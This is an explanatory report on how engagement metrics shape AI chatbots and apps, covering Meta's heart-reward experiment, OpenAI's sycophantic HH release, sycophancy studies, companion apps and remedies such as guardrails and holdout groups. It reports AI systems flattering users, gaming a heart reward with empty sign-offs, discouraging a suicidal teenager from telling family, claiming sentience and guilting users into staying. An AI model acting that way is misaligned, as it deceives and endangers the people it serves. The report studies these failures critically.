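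Meta has published figures from a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly, so the replies with hearts were a small and unusual sample.

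The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety and different weights on predicted hearts. They compared them in a live A/B test:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Helpfulness and safety scores both fell when the researchers added hearts to the reward, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version, although the paper's summary says the chatbot maintained both while gaining hearts. The tone became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which collected hearts without helping anyone. The predictor also tended to give proper refusals low scores, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues recommend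 using the predictor only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

### The test that HH won

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. It ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat, and safety evaluations that focused on malicious users. Experienced staff talked to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small share of users then tried the model in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

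OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up from users, then counted thumbs-up in the A/B test to judge whether the model served them better. The test was therefore a weak check for flattery, because a model that had learned to flatter would also do well on it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

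Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. The company says it had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few testers, and that choosing the test results was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal review. But a reader of OpenAI's post alone would conclude that the company had missed the problem, when by the employees' account the team had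 identified it and been overruled.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its model prohibited sycophancy, but none of the evaluations the company required before a release measured it, so OpenAI had no test that could have settled the argument. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day.

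That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI said GG's replies were "more balanced", but it was one of the last couple of updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place for months.

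People liked HH in a test but hated it in public. One explanation is that compliments become tiresome with repetition. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The public also noticed things that a test does not record. An A/B test adds up thousands of small approvals, but a single absurd reply can embarrass a company once somebody posts it. The people who complained loudest may not have been typical, though, and the average user may have enjoyed HH, as the test suggested.

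Some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to increase use. Lambert thinks the flattery was an ordinary training error that OpenAI lacked the tests to catch, and reports that people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were hardly thinking about retention. The Times found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both reports can be true, since the people who trained HH may have given no thought to return visits even though the company chose it over other candidates partly because its users came back more often.

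### Distress that nobody was searching for

In March 2025, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI had an investigations team that looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

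The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August. A count of returning users would not have revealed this harm, because many of these people came back every day and stayed for hours.

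Some OpenAI employees had foreseen the danger. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and OpenAI's safety researchers learned that distressed users were relying on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. The two companies later stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By 2025 OpenAI had hired rapidly, including many people from companies that try to keep users on a screen, and had made return visits central to its product work.

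Only after releasing a new model, GPT-5, in August 2025 did OpenAI publish an estimate of how common such conversations were. In a sample, 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that means

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

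800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of heightened attachment

Even if all 560,000 had doubled their use, the average would have risen by only 0.07 percent, too little for a product team to notice.

A small A/B test might well have missed an increase in distress even if OpenAI had looked for it directly. With 100,000 people in each group, about 70 would show signs of distress under the old model. If the new model made those signs a quarter more common, about 88 people would show them, and a difference of 18 between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. To detect a rare harm reliably, a company needs a much larger test or a way of studying the few people at risk.

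The 0.07 percent doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people with psychosis will use any product this popular, and the estimate covers possible signs in conversations rather than diagnoses. It also dates from after the release of GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, so the rate in the spring could have been different. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

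### What the OpenAI and MIT study can show

Before the HH episode, OpenAI had already studied how ChatGPT affected its users emotionally. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. At the end they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

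People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw others less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so this isn't strong evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, although news reports often present it that way. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that effect.

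On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but saw other people slightly less. Since every participant used a chatbot, nobody can tell whether either change would have happened without one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

People randomly assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for those assigned text, so the voice raised time spent by about 42 percent. At equal amounts of use, the voice users were also less lonely and less dependent than the text users, though this advantage faded among the heaviest users. This second comparison is less reliable because the voice itself changed how long people talked, and people who talk for six minutes by text may differ from those who do so by voice. Still, the voice increased engagement without producing the worse outcomes one might have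 expected.

Heavy use in this study was also modest. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, so the trial provides little evidence about use like theirs.

In a companion paper on ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and analysed 4,076 survey responses. They compared random users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with people who had been among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. They concluded that researchers should study particular groups of users and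 not rely on platform-wide figures.

Fang's paper is dated March 25, 2025, a month before OpenAI chose HH based on overall averages. So the company's own researchers already had evidence that studying the average user was a poor way to find this kind of harm. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release approval process.

### Do people come back to a chatbot that flatters them?

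If people disliked flattery, they would return less often to a sycophantic chatbot, and a company could rely on return visits to detect sycophancy. Several experiments have tested whether people dislike flattery, and their results at first seem contradictory.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, and found that they did so 49 percent more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's community to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

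In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that took the opposite view. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

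The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though, because the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people would want to talk to it again, and most chatbots aren't like that. Participants also only said they intended to return.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say that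 it gave the most objective advice.

In a separate trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, it is a harm that return visits would not reveal, because a person who finds friends slightly less satisfying has one more reason to open the chatbot.

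Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found the opposite preference. The economists gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. When it was prompted to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again when their choice could affect which chatbot they got, though this result was only marginally significant.

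These studies compared a sycophantic chatbot with different alternatives:

| Study | The alternative | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that told users they were wrong | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | The sycophantic one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot | The ordinary one |

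People may like some flattery and dislike too much. If so, a company that wants return visits would not make its chatbot absurdly flattering, but it would also have a reason not to make it neutral. How much flattery people like may also depend on the subject, since they probably want more reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

Conlon and Schwardmann also give a reason to worry less about ordinary chatbots. After talking to one, people who leaned in opposite directions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 percent of 249 experts had predicted they would move apart. The chatbot apparently gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias, and regular users seemed to allow for that bias. The economists also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. But replies to opening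 messages don't show how a model behaves after several hours of conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality, and the worst reported cases occurred in such conversations.

Evidence about actual return visits comes mostly from the companies. HH brought people back more often in its A/B test. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that engagement fell when OpenAI later made ChatGPT less sycophantic. The author discloses that their partner works at Anthropic. ChatGPT was also losing ground to Google's Gemini at the time, so the cause of the fall is uncertain. Still, both reports suggest that making ChatGPT more flattering increased visits, at around the level of flattery it had in 2025.

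### What OpenAI's goals would reward

OpenAI did not always track use closely. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had an outside company measure how many people used it each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because some researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. Without these figures, OpenAI would have struggled to learn whether ChatGPT was useful to the public. Within about two years, OpenAI was using them to help choose which model to release to the public.

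After the HH episode, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". OpenAI said it did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. It also introduced reminders to take a break in long sessions.

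Dropping time spent as a metric removes the reward for dragging out a conversation. But counting return visits still gives no credit for solving a problem so completely that the person doesn't need to return.

GPT-5, released that month, pushed back more against delusions, and a psychiatrist who led a comparison of the two models told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and begged for GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and said it would monitor usage before deciding when to retire it. According to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. That count made the model look nearly worthless, but some of the remaining users were so attached to it that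 they tried to rebuild it on their own computers, and to a few people losing it felt like a bereavement.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This gave the metric much more weight than in August, when OpenAI said it paid attention to return visits. A team with about ten weeks to add tens of millions of daily visits has a reason to reconsider warmth and flattery, even if nobody asks it to. It could also reach the goal honestly, with faster answers and fewer mistakes.

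Advertising followed in 2026. Altman had postponed work on it in December 2025 to concentrate on ChatGPT, but The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes a rush of new tools for advertisers. If advertisers pay for views or clicks, longer conversations can bring in more revenue because each extra message is another place to show an ad, whereas under a fixed monthly subscription it only uses more computing power.

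*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on December 3, 2026 that the company's north star would be "time-discounted revenue". Brockman called weekly users a proxy for revenue because it takes "a second step" to turn them into revenue. In August 2025, the company had presented returning users as a proxy for usefulness.

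Time-discounted revenue counts a dollar for less the later it arrives. If R is the revenue in month t and r is the monthly discount rate, the total is

R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + ...

Suppose a warmer chatbot brings in an extra $4 million a month for six months, then loses $5 million a month for the next 18 as people tire of it or sue. Over two years the net loss is $66 million, or about $23 million with a discount of 5 percent a month, so discounting alone doesn't necessarily hide the damage. But Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, and over six months the same change makes $24 million.

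| Goal | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits (August 2025) | Being useful often, or hard to do without | Problems solved for good |
| 5% more daily users (October 2025) | New users and more frequent visits | Why people came |
| Advertising (2026) | More chances to show ads | Whether the extra conversation helped |
| Time-discounted revenue (December 2026) | Customers and advertisers who pay soon | Harm that costs money late or never |

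For some users, revenue could be a better goal than daily use. OpenAI says its revenue from businesses is growing quickly, and a company that pays for help with its accounts will probably notice if the chatbot agrees with every mistake. A lonely person who talks to the free version all night adds as much to the daily user count as an accountant, but brings in little money unless advertisers pay for the conversation. The advantage of revenue over daily use would therefore shrink if advertising grew.

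### Meta, Anthropic and Google

Meta is unusually open about aiming for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth is how much they used them if they used them at all.

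A model can't be trained directly on future usage, so Nie and colleagues built reward models as a proxy for it. The main one was based on trained reviewers' rankings of how engaging replies were. Others were based on data from users, and the team used predictions of whether a person would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. They then tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, the best by 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The chatbots also improved in ways users would probably welcome, such as following instructions more reliably.

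Version 12, the exception, is a clear case of an over-optimised proxy. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual range. On prompts from Meta's own testers, the figure was 43.7 percent, and in the live test depth fell by 2.9 percent. In response, the team set a rule that the figure for real users' prompts should stay below 65 percent.

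That rule is sensible, but it protects engagement, which is only a proxy for what users gain. The reward model is in turn a proxy for engagement. Nie and colleagues could detect if the reward model failed to predict engagement because they measured engagement a week later. They report breadth and depth as the main signs of success in every test, and neither would show if engagement failed to reflect what users gain.

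*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines extreme chatbot use, in some cases involving tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 percent longer. The causation may run the other way, since people in long conversations may be more likely to turn romantic. Either way, a reward for keeping users talking would favour such messages unless separate safety rules excluded them.

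Less is known about how Anthropic and Google use engagement figures. Anthropic took sycophancy seriously enough to test for it before OpenAI required such a test. However, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were among the 11 models studied by Cheng and colleagues, which on average endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. Testing for sycophancy evidently doesn't remove it, and a model can learn it from human raters even if its maker never sets a target for return visits. Google also added to the pressure on OpenAI. According to Platformer, Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, the month of OpenAI's Code Orange.

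### Companion and therapy apps

Companion apps use some of the same methods as the imaginary homework app with its streaks. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky also ranks users on leaderboards. Some apps without daily rewards have the companion express worry when a user has been away. This may make a lonely person feel guilty, and it is harder to recognise as marketing than a notification about a lost streak.

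*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies the moment when a user says goodbye. Many users say goodbye even though they could just close the app, and the most engaged users do it more. The company learns from a goodbye that the user wants to stop, which a social network can rarely learn from someone scrolling a feed. The paper describes companion apps that exploit this signal to prolong the conversation. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their revenue depends directly on engagement.

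However, not everyone keeps using a companion chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to use a companion chatbot daily and others to play word games. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, 14 of 65 chatbot users had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. This is good evidence that companion chatbots don't automatically form a habit in people assigned to use them, but weaker evidence about people who seek them out because they are lonely.

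The hardest case to judge is Ash, a mental-health chatbot. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites Ash's instructions, tries the new versions on real users and keeps the best, judged mainly by whether people return the next day. The developers considered a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression, but many users would not fill it in or would drop out before the end, whereas the app logs return visits automatically. The developers also cite evidence that people who engage more with Ash improve more on that questionnaire, and argue that a chatbot can't help people who never come back.

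These are better reasons than most companies give for an engagement metric, because the developers checked it against a clinical measure. But the link they cite comes from people who used an earlier version of Ash. Perhaps those people kept using it because they were recovering and had the energy, in which case bringing others back would not help them recover. Each round of rewriting also selects whatever wording brings people back, which could be better advice or warmer agreement. The developers could find out whether each new version helps users recover by giving the questionnaire to a few thousand of its users, chosen at random, which would cost much less than surveying everyone.

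## Ways to keep metrics tied to users, and the case for metrics

Most remedies for a misleading metric are also metrics, and a questionnaire for a few thousand of Ash's users would be one too. A company could stop using metrics, but it would still have to decide what to build, and that decision would go to the most senior person or to whoever had the best anecdote or the loudest complaint.

### What companies lose without metrics

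Complaints from the most vocal users are a poor guide to what most users need. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity on a platform, and that some people report or block others to help their own account or cause. A company that set its priorities by complaints would serve these people first. A survey of randomly chosen users gives people who rarely complain the same chance of being heard as everyone else.

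Without measurement, a well-meaning manager can also miss the bad effects of a change that sounds obviously good. Many critics of ranked feeds would rather see the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram tried something close to this on random groups of users in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The ordinary feeds had been limiting that material because they ranked posts by quality as well as by predicted engagement.

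Instagram's critics depend on metrics too. Béjar knew what had happened to his daughter, but he needed a survey to find out how many other teenagers had similar experiences.

### Three ways to meet a target

Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, an essay for people who run companies, argues that the law is too vague to act on because it describes a danger but "doesn't tell you what to do about it". The essay prefers a list from industrial quality control of three things people can do under pressure to meet a target: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. The statistician Donald Wheeler credits the list to Brian Joiner.

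Commoncog's example is a factory that has to make 10,000 widgets a month. After a good month, the staff can hide the surplus and count it towards the next one. After a bad month, they can fetch finished widgets from the warehouse, unpack them and run them past the counting machine again. The English hospitals that Thomas and Uminsky describe found similar ways to meet their targets for emergency waiting times:

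| Response | Factory | Hospital | Homework app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the system | Find out why the line is slow | Treat emergency patients faster | Repair the equation editor |
| Distort the system | Save a surplus for next month | Cancel operations to borrow their staff | Add streaks |
| Distort the data | Count old widgets again | Call stretchers in a hallway "beds" | Count a dismissed alert as a visit |

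Managers should therefore make improving the system easier than the other two responses. Shouting about the target does the opposite, because improvement takes time and the people working on the system may not yet know what drives the result.

Amazon's weekly business review is Commoncog's main example of how to keep metrics tied to users. Executives go through 400 to 500 metrics in 60 to 90 minutes and spend most of the time on those that staff can change directly, such as how many products are in stock. They keep checking whether changes in those metrics lead to changes in results such as sales.

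To widen its selection, Amazon once rewarded teams for creating new product pages. The teams added thousands of items, many of which few people wanted, and sales didn't rise. Amazon then counted page views instead of pages. Later it measured the share of views where the product was in stock, and finally the share where it was in stock and ready for two-day delivery. Amazon's finance department, which had no stake in the figures looking good, certified the data and could investigate any number.

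The essay's author worked on explaining this method for a consultancy that teaches it, so the account may be too favorable. But the product pages are a good example of a company catching a bad target early. Amazon caught it because it also tracked sales, which the extra pages didn't improve. If a social network used the same meeting to check whether streaks raise daily users, it would find that they do, and the executives would keep them. The method ties a team's target to a result the company already tracks, which helps users only if that result is related to their interests.

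### Guardrails and holdout groups

A guardrail metric is easier to enforce if the company decides in advance how much deterioration it will accept. According to Smart Bear's *Selecting the right product metrics (KPIs)* (2023), teams at the web-hosting company WP Engine act on such a metric only when it crosses a threshold. They agree on the thresholds in regular meetings rather than during an emergency. Otherwise they would have to decide what counts as harm while a profitable launch was waiting.

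Small losses can still add up. Suppose a company blocks any feature that lowers satisfaction by more than 0.3 percent, and launches 30 features that each lower it by 0.2 percent. All 30 pass, and satisfaction ends at

0.998³⁰ = 94.2%

of where it started.

A guardrail can also be too broad. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't move general satisfaction enough for a test to detect, so a rule against lowering it would let almost anything through. One platform at their workshop found that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact from strangers among teenagers but found it hard to improve their well-being in general. Similarly, an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent without affecting broad measures of well-being. (This is a less favourable result than the Shorenstein Center's account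 of Project Daisy.)

A holdout group would show the accumulated loss from the 30 features, because its members got none of them. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules and weaker protection against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4 percent more views, but after two years they were less active. A team that had judged the rules by the first month would have removed them.

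But two years is a long time to wait, and some users have the worse version throughout. Comparing activity alone also can't show that a feature is habit-forming. Instagram learned more from a holdout group in 2020 by asking people in the group about bullying. Recent changes had not made bullying less common, but people who had received the changes described it as less severe.

### The people an average hides

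Breaking results down by group helps when a company knows which groups to check. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user. A company can do this without knowing anyone's diagnosis, because it already logs what each user sees.

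Analysts should define heavy users by their behavior before the test. If they use behavior during the test, a compulsive feature will turn more people into heavy users, and the heavy users who have the feature will no longer be comparable to those who don't.

They should also choose the groups beforehand. Someone who checks 20 unrelated groups, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A team that wants to launch can then dismiss a real alarm as chance. The smallest groups are the hardest to study, and they may include the people at greatest risk.

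### Asking users, by survey or in person

Experience surveys can measure what logs don't record, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give anything below four on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the answer options positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that mild approval no longer got the top score. People also tire of answering. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a news service that got few replies to its weekly surveys even though it kept them very short. Its developers were considering paying people to respond, which would probably bring in more answers but might attract people who mainly want the money.

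Conversations with users can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a survey. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who points out that "we cannot know in advance every phenomenon users will experience". In a discussion on Commoncog's forum, the essay's author reports that the former Amazon executive Colin Bryar believes in understanding customers first, then using data to test the resulting ideas. A few interviews can't show how common a problem is, and people who have left the product are hard to find. Choosing whom to call helps, since three students who turned an alert off will probably teach the team more about it than thirty who never noticed it.

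### Judgement and pay

A company could let a named person stop a launch even when the metrics are good, as OpenAI promised to do after the HH episode. This would have helped the testers who thought HH felt off. But the person works for the executives who want the launch, and a veto gives up visible revenue to prevent harm that no one will see. The person may also have tastes that most users don't share.

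One way to limit both risks is to make the veto temporary. It could delay a launch for two weeks while somebody designs a test of the objection. With HH, that would have meant testing for sycophancy. Objectors would have to write down what they expect to go wrong, and after a year the company could check how often they had been right. Most of the evidence for vetoes of any kind comes from cases like HH, in which a company later wished it had used one.

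How staff are paid matters because a bonus tied to daily users can make them lose interest in every other remedy. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products each customer held as a sign of a lasting relationship and pressed employees to raise it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, client service and integrity. The telecommunications company SoftBank set performance measures over three time horizons.

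An employee would find it harder to fake seven things than one. But somebody has to judge a colleague's integrity, which leaves room for favouritism. If six criteria are opinions and the seventh is a number, people may also use the number to settle most arguments. Neither example includes figures on whether the work improved.

*trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that managers who worry about Goodhart's law are often micromanaging, and should instead specify the output they want and the resources available, then let staff decide how to produce it. This is good advice for a team that has to stop an app crashing, but if the team has to make students better off, somebody still has to choose a proxy for the output.

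### A recommender that tests less certain items

Platforms can sometimes serve users better without measuring how much those users benefit. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows a person two items at a time. The person picks one or does something else. Popular items have the same basic value, 1, for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and have a small negative value for the rest. For example, one person in 10,000 might value a niche item at 9,999 while everyone else values it at −1, for an average of zero.

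Random variation in each item's appeal means that people don't always choose the same type. If the two items have basic values V₁ and V₂, then

chance of picking one = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

where e is about 2.718. Two popular items get picked 84.5 percent of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, someone who dislikes niche items picks something only 75.5 percent of the time. When very few people like niche items, a platform that maximises engagement will therefore never show them, and it will never find out who would have loved them.

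Besbes and colleagues propose starting everyone on one popular and one niche item. A person who likes niche items keeps choosing them, and the platform keeps showing them. A person who doesn't will pick the niche item only 9 percent of the time, and the first time they pass it over, the platform goes back to two popular items. On average this takes 1.1 rounds, so testing costs very little engagement if the platform cares about the future. In the table, the weight on the next round is how much the platform values engagement then compared with engagement now:

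| Weight on the next round | Engagement | Average user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The 53 percent gain is an average; nearly all of it goes to the one person in 10,000, and everyone else loses slightly during the test. By the same formulas, if one person in 100 liked niche items, a platform with a weight of 0.99 would have a selfish reason to run the test, because it would increase engagement. In this model, engagement conflicts with user value because a tiny minority gains an enormous amount, while the metric counts each of their choices only once.

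The model also assumes that people's tastes don't change, that they never tire of a type of item and that they choose what is best for them. Besbes and colleagues drop some other assumptions in simulations where the platform has no information about how tastes vary. It shows both types for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type the person chose more often. The results are similar to the model's when few people like niche items. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences, which matter most for compulsive use, for future work. If somebody keeps choosing an item because they can't stop, the platform in the model will count those choices as a sign that they love it.

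A sleep campaign on a short-video platform shows how this might happen. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed, showing them to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose 14.75 percent and total use rose 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

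Luo and colleagues propose an explanation that closely resembles the Besbes model. The recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. The campaign made it test those videos, people responded, and it kept recommending similar ones. Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match between people and content. That may be true for afternoon viewing, but it poorly describes the effect on people the campaign was supposed to get to bed.

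### A launch review for a 2 percent gain

A dashboard of total use would have shown the sleep campaign as a success. A launch review needs more evidence than that. Suppose the imaginary homework app has a new evening alert about any exercise a student has started but not finished. In an eight-week test with 200,000 students in each group, the alert raises return visits by 2 percent, from 5.0 to 5.1 a week.

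The first step is to establish what problem the alert solves. The team says that students start exercises and forget them. Before building anything, it interviewed 30 students who had missed a deadline, and 11 said they had forgotten. Most of the others had not understood the work. So the alert could help about a third of these students, and if it does, they should hand in more homework.

The team agreed in writing on two rules before the test. The share of homework handed in must be at least one percentage point higher, according to teachers' records, which are available for 20,000 students in each group. Among the 5 percent of students who used the app most before the test, the share who say it kept them up later than they wanted must not rise by more than two percentage points.

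The extra visits come mainly from those heavy users. They went from 20 visits a week to 21.2, which accounts for

0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06

of the 0.1 extra visits, or 60 percent of the gain. Return visits can't show whether they are doing more homework, so the team surveys all 10,000 heavy users in each group and gets 2,000 replies from each. In the control group, 12 percent say the app kept them up too late. Among those who got the alert, it is 15 percent. That difference is nearly three times its standard error. If the team had surveyed random students instead, 2,000 replies would have included only about 100 heavy users, too few to detect it.

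The team also phones 15 heavy users. Several say that the alert keeps appearing for optional exercises they never meant to finish, and that they open the app at night to make it go away.

| Measure | Rule fixed before the test | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | None | +2.0% | +0.8% |
| Homework handed in | At least +1 point | +1.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Heavy users kept up too late | At most +2 points | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |

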